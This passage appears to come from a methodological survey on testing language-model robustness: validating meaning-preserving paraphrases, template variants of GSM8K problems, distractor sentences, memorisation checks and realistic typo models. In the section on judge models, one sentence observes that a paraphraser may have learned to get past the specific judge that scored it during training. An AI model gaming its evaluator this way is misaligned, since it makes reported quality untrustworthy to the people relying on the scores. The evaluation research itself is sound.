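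Could broken questions also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU? This is a hypothesis, and nobody appears to have tested it. Suppose that synonyms made a share *s* of the questions unanswerable, so that every model had to guess among four options on those questions. A model with clean accuracy *a* would then lose

*s* × (*a* − 25 percent).

A model that answered most questions correctly would lose a lot of accuracy, while one already at chance would lose none. Larger models have higher clean accuracy on MMLU, so they would lose more even if every model were equally robust. With *s* at 16 percent, the formula gives the following losses.

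| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from the formula | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The fit is close for four of the five models and poor for Qwen3-4B. But the same pattern would appear if every question were still valid and each model lost a fixed share of the answers it knew. Either way, the correlation of 0.84 is weak evidence that larger models are more fragile, because in relative terms GPT-OSS-120b lost 11 percent of its clean accuracy and the much smaller Qwen3-4B lost 15 percent. Testing the hypothesis would require removing the broken items by hand and recalculating the losses.

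### Why unchecked rewordings are hard to trust

Earlier automatic attacks on text classifiers also had trouble preserving meaning. Many of these attacks, published around 2019 to 2021, swapped synonyms until the classifier gave a wrong answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* found that the edits made by two leading attacks of this kind often changed the meaning, and that 38 percent introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers required the edited text to be closer to the original, so that human readers agreed that the meaning survived, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

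*Adversarial GLUE*, a 2021 benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues, similarly found that, across 14 attack methods, about 90 percent of the automatically generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators as well.

A program that searches for rewordings that make the model fail will collect invalid questions faster than a random generator does, because the easiest way to get a different answer is to change the question's meaning. A paraphraser trained to cause errors has the same problem, and only a good meaning check can limit it.

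### Four checks and a control

Testers judge the other checks by comparing them with the judgments of human annotators. Romanou and colleagues asked three experts to read 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and edit. The experts first decided whether the edit had changed or removed information that a reader needs to reliably reach the same answer. If it had, they recorded whether it had damaged a logical word, a mathematical expression or a scientific term. The experts agreed on 89 percent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

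Annotation is more error-prone when nearly all the items are good. Three annotators rated the GPT-4o paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98 percent of the marks were 4 or 5. With so little variation, it is hard to tell whether the annotators agreed or gave high marks out of habit. Romanou and colleagues therefore added deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5 percent of the sample, to see whether annotators would use the lower marks.

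Judge models can compare every paraphrase with its original question, but the result depends on the instruction they are given. Yu and colleagues wrote one that is specific enough to copy. The judge must reject a paraphrase that adds a condition, leaves out the main subject of the question, or changes a name, time, place, number or relationship. It must accept changes of style, structure and word order.

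The paper compares three judges with human annotators on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5 percent of the trained model's paraphrases, Qwen3-235B 85.8 percent and Kimi-K2 83.7 percent. Human annotators, who read a sample covering 100 questions, accepted 83 percent. The paper does not report how often the judges and humans agreed on individual paraphrases, so they may have rejected different ones despite the similar averages. DeepSeek-V3, which was also the judge during training, had the highest acceptance rate. This would be expected if the paraphraser had learned to get past that particular judge, although the differences are small.

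The model that judges a rewording should ideally come from a different family than the model that wrote it. GPT-4o both wrote and rated the Brittlebench paraphrases. Its rating matched the rounded human average 83 percent of the time, but their rank correlation was only 0.45, so it was much worse at picking out the weaker paraphrases than the match rate suggests.

**Edit distance**, usually divided by the length of the longer text, measures how much the text changed but not whether its meaning did. Changing "objects" to "items" in "Which of these objects is opaque?" gives a distance of 0.15. Inserting "not" before "opaque" gives a smaller distance, 0.11, although it reverses the question.

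**Embedding similarity** compares the lists of numbers, called embeddings, that a model uses to represent each text. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Brittlebench's edits, excluding paraphrases, averaged 0.962. This average is hard to interpret without the score for edits that change the meaning. Those might also score high, since two questions that differ only by a "not" share almost all their words.

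Tran compared embedding similarity and edit distance with a judge model's verdicts. Embedding similarity rose and fell with the verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57), but edit distance was only weakly related to them (−0.37). Tran therefore combined the judge with edit distance. If the judge accepts a pair and the distance is large, the pair is not just a near copy.

To see whether the check can reject a bad rewording, the tester adds a control: edits that change the meaning. Tran's judge rated 15 percent of the pairs with such edits as having the same meaning, compared with an average of 67 percent for edits meant to preserve it. Running the check also revealed two bugs in the library's code.

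This control was easy because it included edits such as hidden instructions. In one of Tran's worked examples, the judge missed a subtler change. The perturbation was meant to reframe the task while keeping the task and the answer the same. It turned "What is the capital of France" into a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge labelled the pair "same". The published table cuts off the rest of the question, but a question that begins "Why did" asks for a reason, so "Paris" is unlikely to answer it. A better control would include near misses of this kind, with a different question word, an added "not" or one changed number.

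### Two validations that seem to disagree

Romanou and colleagues used a judge model to check their edits and report that 99.8 percent of judged cases kept all the crucial information. Tran also used a judge model, which found the same meaning in only 74 percent of pairs with word-level edits. Both sets of edits include typos, deleted function words, and merged and split words.

Most of the gap probably comes from what the two teams asked their judges. Romanou and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether an edit made it impossible to reach the same answer reliably. Tran asked Llama-3.3-70B whether the two texts meant the same thing. For example, the edited question "Which these objects opaque?" is missing function words, but a reader can still choose the brick wall, so the edit passes the Brittlebench check. A judge comparing meanings could reasonably object that the edited text is no longer a sentence.

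Tran's figures for added framing show the same effect. When an edit added an emotional appeal before the text, the judge often decided that the message had changed, although the answer to the question would have been the same.

The texts also differed. Tran's 313 pairs came from only six inputs, including the sentence about the quick brown fox and a JSON schema. Neither has an answer, so the task-centred criterion could not have applied to them. With so few inputs, one odd text can change a percentage a lot, and Tran presents the figures as a demonstration that the check works. The word-level group also contains edits that Romanou and colleagues did not give their judge, such as synonyms and confusable words.

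The Brittlebench figure is the relevant one for judging a benchmark score. GPT-5 checked 2,400 cases, drawn from six benchmarks and four kinds of edit, and found 5 in which the meaning had not survived. It agreed with the human annotators 94 percent of the time. The failures came from damage to small words that carry logic, for example when the program split "greater than" or deleted an "of" between two quantities. If 0.2 percent of the questions are invalid, they can explain at most about 0.2 points of a drop in score, and the drops from these edits were much larger. The 99.8 percent validity rate does not cover paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues rated separately for quality, or synonyms chosen by other methods.

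### Does rewording hurt more than surface noise?

Published answers conflict, even among careful studies.

| Study | Rewording | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Paraphrases by GPT-4o | Typos, lost words, stray spaces | Surface changes did more harm |
| *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* | Synonyms and paraphrases | Typos, scanning errors | Synonyms did the most harm, paraphrases almost none |
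| *FLUKE* | Changes of syntax and style | Flipped letters | Rewording did more harm overall, but it depended on the task |
| *AgentDiff* | Paraphrases and synonyms by a small model | Reordered sentences, new layout, an irrelevant sentence | Rewording changed many more answers |

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six tasks with small edits ranging from spelling to dialect. According to the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o made the edits and people then validated them. Performance dropped more with natural, fluent edits than with flipped letters. Larger models were more robust only to surface-level edits, and reasoning models were less robust than their base models on some tasks. Negation caused the largest drop, but it often changes what a sentence says, so testers should not treat that drop as a loss from meaning-preserving edits.

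Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, report the largest gap between the effects of rewording and changes of presentation. They tested ten models as agents, which work through a problem in several steps and may call on tools. The models solved arithmetic problems, competition mathematics and questions that require evidence from several documents, in 68 combinations of model, benchmark and working method. Zhang and Guo counted how often the final answer differed from the model's answer to the original question. After they matched the edits by edit distance, rewording changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes of presentation did. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of the 68 combinations.

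Several details in the paper weaken this figure. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and a slightly larger Qwen model filtered out those it judged to have changed the question. When Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B with a different instruction, it kept the meaning in only 64.7 percent of cases. The presentation edits were less likely to alter the meaning, because they came from fixed rules and passed a mechanical check that numbers, units and question words were intact. When another model re-examined 1,486 of the first judge's decisions, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.50. With the second judge's verdicts, rewording had a larger effect than the presentation edits in just 20 of 36 combinations.

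The size of the gap also depends heavily on which models Zhang and Guo include. Without the Qwen models it is 11.1 points, which implies an average of about 40 points for the combinations with a Qwen model. They also tested a new model, Qwen2.5-14B, with an analysis fixed in advance. In the four combinations where they expected a clear gap, it averaged 1.1 points. The table for that test includes 28 combinations from the original models, and rewording had the larger effect in only 14 of them, which is hard to reconcile with 64 out of 68. Rewording may well disturb agents more than layout changes do, but 19.7 points is not a reliable estimate of how much more.

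The studies conflict less once it is clear what each one compared. Part of the conflict comes from how the questions were reworded. A strong model that rewrites the whole question can keep every technical term and still produce fluent text, while a dictionary, or a model prompted to replace words, produces odd phrases and sometimes wrong ones. This probably explains why, in one study of grading, synonyms gave the worst results and paraphrases were harmless.

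"Surface noise" also covers very different edits. The layout edits in AgentDiff changed the text much less than its paraphrases did, with an average edit distance of 0.08 against 0.48. Matching by edit distance reduces this imbalance, but the study's presentation changes include no typos, so it doesn't measure their effect. Whether synonyms or typos do more harm can also depend on how many typos the tester adds, since the losses that Kodavali and Singh measured grew steeply with severity.

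The studies also measure failure differently. Zhang and Guo count every changed answer, which gives a higher number than the drop in accuracy. Yu and colleagues count a question as failed if any of five paraphrases fails, which gives a higher number still. To find out whether rewording or typos matter more for a particular system, a tester has to try both on the same questions, with the same measure and at severities its users would plausibly produce.

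### A checking procedure

The following steps suit a benchmark with known answers. They need a few hours of human reading and one pass of a judge model.

1. **Write the criterion as a question.** For most benchmarks it is: "Does the new version still have the same correct answer, and does it still contain everything needed to find it?" Annotators and the judge model should get identical wording.

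2. **Protect what must not change.** Lock names, numbers, units, negations, technical terms and the answer options. In tasks like SQuAD, lock the answer in the passage too. Anyone who wants to know what happens when the options change should make that a separate test.

3. **Reword, and keep a record.** Use a capable model, ask for a list of replacements and delete unchanged copies. Then measure how far each text moved. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses five levels of severity and files each reworded question under the level it measures, whatever level the tester requested. A rewrite requested at level 3 that turns out as mild as level 2 counts as level 2.

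4. **Prepare a control.** Take some original questions and change the meaning slightly, with an added "not", a changed number or a different question word. Mix these into the sample without marking them, at about one pair in twenty or more.

5. **Have at least two people read a sample.** A hundred pairs for each rewording method is a reasonable minimum. The readers should work separately and should not see any model's answers. If they find no failures in 100 pairs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

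6. **Run a judge model on every pair.** Choose one from a different family than the model that did the rewording. Compare its verdicts with the human ones pair by pair, and count how many control items it accepts. If it accepts many of them, or often disagrees with the readers, rewrite its instructions and run it again.

7. **Discard the failures before looking at any scores.** Remove the same questions for every model, and calculate clean accuracy again on the questions that remain. Otherwise the clean and reworded scores describe different sets of questions.

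8. **Read the flips.** Invalid questions collect among those that went from right to wrong, so read a sample of them, together with an equal number whose result did not change. Reading only the failures, and excusing the unfair ones, would make the model look more robust than it is.

9. **Compare the loss with the share of invalid questions.** If 3 percent of the remaining questions are still invalid, they could explain up to 3 points of the accuracy drop. A drop of 2 points would then be no evidence of fragility, and a drop of 8 points would leave at least 5 to explain.

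## Changing names, numbers and surrounding sentences

Rewording a question leaves its names and quantities the same, but templates let a tester change those too. The tester replaces the names and numbers in a word problem with slots and writes a formula that calculates the answer from the values in them. A program can then fill the slots with different values to produce dozens of versions of the question, each with a known answer.

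### Turning a question into a template

The best-known templates come from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. In one of these problems, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the model has to work out how many balls came in the tube. The formula for every version is

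balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings).

The last two columns below are illustrations.

| Slot | Original | New name | New name and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | Amira | Amira |
| Blocks | 31 | 31 | 47 |
| Animals | 8 | 8 | 62 |
| Rings | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Total | 62 | 62 | 267 |
| Answer | 14 | 14 | 120 |

The numbers need some restrictions. Here the total must exceed the number of toys Sophie already had, and in other problems a division must give a whole number.

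Changing the name leaves the answer at 14 and removes no information, so it preserves the problem's meaning. Changing the numbers gives a different answer and preserves only the method of two additions and a subtraction. A model can use the right method on both versions and still fail the one with new numbers, because 267 − 147 is harder than 62 − 48. Testers who change numbers therefore need to control for harder arithmetic, so they can tell a misunderstanding of the problem from an arithmetic mistake such as forgetting to carry a digit.

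### GSM-Symbolic and the kiwi problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the method famous with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Each prompt included eight solved examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

Changing only the names kept accuracy close to the score on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered it further and made it vary more from one set of versions to the next. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for six of the models. The last column is from GSM-NoOp, a separate test that adds a relevant-looking sentence that doesn't affect the answer.

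| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With a sentence that looks relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

In one of the NoOp questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another question listed current prices and included a remark that prices had been 10 percent lower the year before, and o1-preview calculated the customer's bill from last year's prices.

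The paper's much-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points. Phi-3-mini scored 83.7 percent on the full GSM8K test set and 18.0 percent on the NoOp questions, a relative drop of about 78 percent.

### Pattern matching and the replies

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models do not reason formally. They argued that a model matches a problem to similar ones in its training data and copies the steps. In their view, the model turns every statement into an operation because training problems rarely contain irrelevant information. They also argued that a new name or number would not confuse a student who understood the mathematics.

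Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the published scores and disputed Mirzadeh and colleagues' claims about names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the spread in scores between question sets as a sign of fragility. For Gemma-2-9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points. But a model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly will, by luck alone, score between about 72 and 88 on most sets of 100 questions, so a spread of that size is unsurprising.

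Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found no significant difference between the original and new questions for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did worse on the new versions and one did better. Two of those four results may come from a mistake in the original table, which gives Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the new questions, 25.6 percent, although they scored 50 and 33 percent on the originals. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also share a score. When Ivanova and colleagues tested one model from each family together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

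Ivanova and colleagues also argued that the new arithmetic was harder. The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print for the toy problem draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original values of 62 and 14. Ivanova and colleagues used the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B on plain sums to estimate how often each model would get all three calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1 percent with these ranges and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

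A result from one template may not hold for all hundred, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had some evidence that calculation errors don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. They checked the calculations that Gemma-2-9B wrote out in its solutions and found that 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by a little over two points, but Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 7.9 points.

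Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and did not treat the 50 versions of each question as independent. Eight models showed a significant change, before any correction for running 20 tests. To measure the size of the numbers, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts digits. For the toy problem, this sum is 5.1 for the original and 7.5 for the illustrative new version. The benchmark's new questions had significantly larger numbers overall, and when the analysis accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

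The remaining losses had several apparent causes. Phi-2's loss disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests weak arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. Pattern matching may therefore explain the losses from changed numbers in two of the 20 models. All 20 have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is more recent than the original study.

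In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will answer every renamed copy of it in the same way, so luck should play almost no part. Gemma-2-9B fails this test because it got some renamed copies wrong after solving the original. The numbers were the same, so harder arithmetic can't be the reason. But a model that uses a sound method and occasionally slips would also fail, so the result shows that Gemma-2-9B is inconsistent but not why.

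None of this touches the kiwi problem. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse with the added sentence.

### Newer models on changed names and numbers

For *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) built templates from 248 questions in nine languages and made five versions of each. Native speakers supplied local names, so "Carla" in the Swahili set could become "Zainabu". The models ran with extended reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be turned off. The table gives accuracy in English.

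| Model | Original | New names, irrelevant sentence | New numbers | New numbers, irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 94.6 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 91.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |

Changing only the numbers lowered every model's score more than new names and an irrelevant sentence did together. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though. GPT-4.1 lost 14.9 points when the numbers changed, while the older GPT-4o lost 0.1 on GSM-Symbolic, which changes both names and numbers. A newer model from the same company is unlikely to be that much more sensitive to these changes, so the two sets of templates probably differ in difficulty.

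Scores fell more in languages with little training data. In Igbo, changing the numbers in the questions lowered GPT-4.1's score from 79.0 to 58.5 percent. Rankings also changed when Xu and colleagues averaged over several versions of each question, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from third place to seventh. They recommend using at least five versions of each question, with different numbers in each.

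*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found a much smaller loss when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems paired with their originals. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and for 1.8 percent of the problems the model solved the original but not the changed version. Letting the model write and run code, so that it didn't have to do the arithmetic itself, did not make it more robust.

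Changing a question's story can lower accuracy even when the calculation stays the same. *GSM-SEM* (2026) found lower scores on variants that kept the intended calculation and the answer, and models specialised for reasoning did only marginally better than others. Some questions became easier, typically because the variant cleared up an ambiguity in the original.

### Is the added sentence really irrelevant?

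Apple did not release the NoOp questions, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to write new ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, did this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one distracting sentence for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered them, and accuracy fell by nearly as much as in the original paper.

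The author next asked GPT-5.5 to sort the sentences into irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant. It judged only 117 of the 945 irrelevant. One of the rejected sentences states that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly changes his score. One of the accepted sentences offers a discount on orders larger than the customer's. On the 117 questions with accepted sentences, the three models lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

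The post concludes that the models had mostly made a sensible guess that the questioner mentioned a fact for a reason. This probably explains much of the drop, but the evidence has two weaknesses. With 117 questions, the test could easily miss a true loss of 3 or 4 points. The audit may also have removed the most tempting distractors along with the unfair ones, since a cautious auditor will call a sentence ambiguous if it invites a wrong calculation. The auditors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, often disagreed, with one keeping 12 percent of the sentences and the other 36 percent (kappa 0.32), although the losses were indistinguishable from zero under either.

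Ambiguity is also a weak explanation for the errors on the kiwi question, because small kiwis still count toward the total. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt the NoOp questions with human review, and Llama-3.3-70B still failed many of them. As a control, they added a second set of questions whose extra sentences contain the same numbers in neutral descriptions. This lets a tester separate the effect of a stray number from that of a misleading hint. They also corrected about half of the failures by adjusting a single setting inside the model, without further training, which is evidence against the idea that the model has no method for such problems.

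### Irrelevant sentences with and without numbers

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted irrelevant sentences into problems. They took sentences without numbers from a list of 20 factual statements, and sentences with numbers from other GSM8K questions. They added as few as one sentence and as many as twice the number in the original problem. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K at these two extremes.

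| Model | Clean | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence, numbers | Twice the length, no numbers | Twice the length, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.41 | 97.04 | 95.74 | 96.74 | 93.93 |
| GPT-4o | 96.28 | 96.06 | 94.31 | 95.22 | 92.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.09 | 94.01 | 84.46 | 90.21 | 67.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.53 | 55.42 | 47.46 | 39.58 | 11.98 |

Adding one sentence without numbers lowered o3's score by 0.4 points, and adding one with numbers lowered it by 1.7. At the highest severity, the drops were 0.7 and 3.5 points. Small models lost far more, and even the sentences without numbers greatly lowered Gemma-2-2B's score.

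The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the numbers, because the two kinds of sentence also come from different sources. A sentence from another word problem mentions people, purchases and prices, so unlike a fact about chemistry, it reads like part of the story and may even change the answer. If "He sells half of them" is added to a problem about a boy and his marbles, for example, a careful reader will halve the marbles. Sun and colleagues inspected the number-free sentences in detail but picked the sentences with numbers at random from questions on different subjects. Their own illustration uses a fairer pair, "He keeps running to exercise" and "He runs 60 meters each sprint".

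Scoring may account for some of OpenAI o3's loss. In one example from the paper, the question is how many of Scotland's ruined castles are unmanned, followed by details of an instalment plan and four people who own paintball guns. o3 correctly found 44 castles, then worked out the cost of the plan and the number of guns. A program that takes the last number in a reply as the answer would mark this wrong. A person might also wonder why those details followed the question, and answer everything to be safe.

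### Keeping the procedure and changing what it is applied to

Word problems mix reading, planning and arithmetic, so a failure can have many causes. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tests models on a task that needs almost no interpretation, counting the items in a list separated by vertical bars. The list has no duplicates or distractors, and only the kind of item changes: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols such as emojis. Accuracy should be the same for every kind of item because the counting procedure is the same.

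The models' accuracy at counting the items in a list varied with the kind of item. The gap between the best and worst kinds was 41 points for o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2, so the paper's headline figure of over 40 percent applies only to o3. With 80 lists for each of the six kinds, chance alone would produce some gap. If a model counted every kind correctly half the time, the gap would still average roughly 14 points. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could therefore be chance, but the gap for o3 is much too large for that.

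Several controls did not remove the larger gaps. Telling the models what separated the items changed o3's gap by about one point and Claude's not at all. Putting a tag around each item did not change o3's gap but cut DeepSeek-V3's to 2.5 points. When Ríos-García and colleagues gave every list the same number of tokens, the gaps stayed above 25 points for all models.

The title's claim that the *meaning* of the items determines performance is less well supported, because the kinds of item also differ in form. A chemical name takes 41 tokens on average, including brackets and digits, and a symbol takes about three. Scrambling the tokens inside each item, which destroys its meaning but keeps its ingredients, made little difference when the prompt named the separator. The paper's appendix suggests that the models respond to the distribution of tokens more than to their meaning. The safest conclusion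 is that o3's counting depends on the kind of text it counts.

In a further test, models could run Python code and had to submit the list together with its count. Accuracy rose, but the gap between kinds of item also widened. To count a list with code, a model first has to copy it into the program, and long chemical names may be harder to copy accurately than city names.

### What variants can show about memorised questions

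GSM8K is public and popular, so its test questions are probably in some models' training data. Those models' scores then overstate how well they solve new problems. Variants help check for this, because a model that has memorized an answer should do well on the original question and worse on a version with new numbers.

A drop in accuracy on the variants may mean that the model memorised the original questions, but harder arithmetic, an ambiguous sentence or a faulty template can cause the same drop. Testers should therefore draw numbers of the same size as the originals, confirm that the template can generate the original question, and run an equal number of new versions of each question. They can also make the same kinds of changes to newly written problems, which the model can't have memorised. If accuracy drops as much on those, that drop must have another cause.

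Changing only the names is a clean test of word-for-word recall, because the answer and the arithmetic stay the same. Most models in *GSM-Symbolic* kept nearly all their accuracy, which is evidence that they did not need the exact text. They might still have learned the solution to that type of problem, which this test cannot detect.

Changing a problem so that it needs a different method can test whether a model is repeating a learned solution. MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems, has a simple version of each problem that the old method still solves and a hard version that it does not. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 94.0 percent of the simple versions and 84.0 percent of the hard ones. This lower accuracy does not prove that models repeated old solutions, because a problem that needs a different method may just be more difficult, and the six models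 in the study changed their problem-solving approach more on the hard versions than on the simple ones.

Sun and colleagues deleted the question and kept only the story. The models still gave the expected answer for 20 to 37 percent of the problems (35 percent for o3). Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but the models could have guessed many of the missing questions. If Josh buys a house, pays for repairs and sees its value rise, the obvious thing to calculate is his profit. Deleting the question from newly written problems would show how often a model can guess it.

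A model that scores as well on variants as on the original questions may still lack a general method for solving such problems. The GSM-Symbolic templates and questions have been public since 2024, and a model trained on them could solve new versions with a method that works only for those 100 templates.

A model's wrong answers are better evidence of why it fails than its average score. An arithmetic slip usually gives a number close to the right one, and misreading the story gives the result of a wrong calculation. If a model answers 14 to the version of the toy problem whose answer is 120, it has very likely seen the original.

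## Testing with the errors that real users and devices produce

Programs and language models made most of the edits described so far. Such edits are easy to produce and repeat, but people don't make mistakes at random. To learn how much accuracy a model loses with real users, a tester needs to know what errors people and their devices make.

### How real errors differ from generated ones

Real errors are concentrated in a minority of queries. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14 percent of health-related search queries contain a typo. By contrast, a program set to misspell 10 percent of words puts a typo in almost every question longer than ten words.

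Clustering of errors matters because the harm is not proportional to their number. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found that accuracy hardly changed until about 12 percent of words contained a typing error, and then fell steeply. Three errors in each of 20 percent of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50 percent, although the total number of errors was similar. If 6 percent of all words in a set of questions contain a typo and the typos are spread evenly, models like these would lose little accuracy. If the typos all fall in one question out of ten, 60 percent of the words in those questions contain one, and the models would probably fail many of them.

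Errors also depend on how people enter text. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters and picking a character from a list, so a slip can produce a well-formed character with the wrong meaning. On a phone, autocorrect can turn a misspelling into a correctly spelled wrong word. The writer's first language also affects which errors appear. For example, Russian speakers often leave out "the" when they write English because Russian has no articles.

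Different errors often occur together, and their effects do not simply add up. When Hu and colleagues added fillers such as "um" to clean written questions, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. But deleting the fillers from simulated transcripts of casual speech, which also had run-on sentences and false starts, recovered none of the lost accuracy.

### Three ways to collect real errors

| Method | What it captures | Main weakness |
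|---|---|---|
| Sample messages from user logs | The full mixture of errors at their true frequency | The messages have no answer key and may contain private information |
| Have people retype or speak test questions | Errors from real hands, voices and devices, with a known answer | People make different errors when they copy a text than when they compose one |
| Fit an error model to a corpus of real mistakes | Any number of plausible errors, on any benchmark | It reproduces only the patterns that its designer measured |

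The tester draws messages at random from logs and removes names and other personal details. One person writes a corrected copy of each message, and an expert writes the right answer. The tester runs the model on the original and corrected messages, and the difference in accuracy is the loss from real errors. The corrected copy should fix mistakes without making a vague question clearer, since that would add information the user never gave.

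Volunteers can retype benchmark questions without changing the answer key, but they may make fewer spelling mistakes than real users because they can see how to spell every word. Reading questions aloud has a similar problem. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) found that speech recognisers did better on read speech than on spontaneous speech. The tester can instead show volunteers a question, hide it, and ask them to put it in their own words on their own phones. Some volunteers will forget a detail, so these versions need the same check for preserved meaning as any other rewording.

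An error model is a set of probabilities estimated by counting mistakes in a corpus. To reproduce the way errors cluster in some messages, a program should first randomly select which messages contain errors, say each with a probability of 14 percent, and then draw the number and kinds of errors for those messages. Misspelling a fixed share of words in every message cannot reproduce this clustering.

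### Typing errors by language and keyboard

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, searched the edit histories of 320,000 Wikipedia pages for corrections that changed a single letter in a word. The number of pairs of misspelled and corrected words ranged from 3,300 for Hindi to 15,000 for German. A program then put the misspellings into test sentences, changing about 9 to 15 percent of the words.

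Nine models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average. They lost about 5 points when they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but less than one point when they had to identify what a user wanted. For the third task, finding names in text, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues simulated keyboard errors because Wikipedia's history has few misspelled names, so the overall averages mix real and simulated errors.

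The single-letter rule also distorts the collection. It excludes "teh" for "the", which differs in two positions, but includes grammatical errors such as the French "je veut" for "je veux". Because the program chose at random which words to replace, the test sentences do not preserve the clustering of the original errors.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* took the error-model approach. Its generator, MulTypo, has keyboard layouts for twelve languages and follows findings from research on typing:

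- Longer words are more likely to contain a typo, in proportion to the square root of their length.
- Errors never affect the first letter and become more likely towards the end of the word.
- A wrong key is always the immediate left or right neighbour of the correct one.
- Two letters can swap places only if different hands type them.
- Inserted letters make up about 15 percent of errors, and replaced, deleted and swapped letters about 28 percent each.

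Each time MulTypo adds a typo to a word, it halves the word's chance of getting another, which spreads typos across words. It also covers only physical keyboards.

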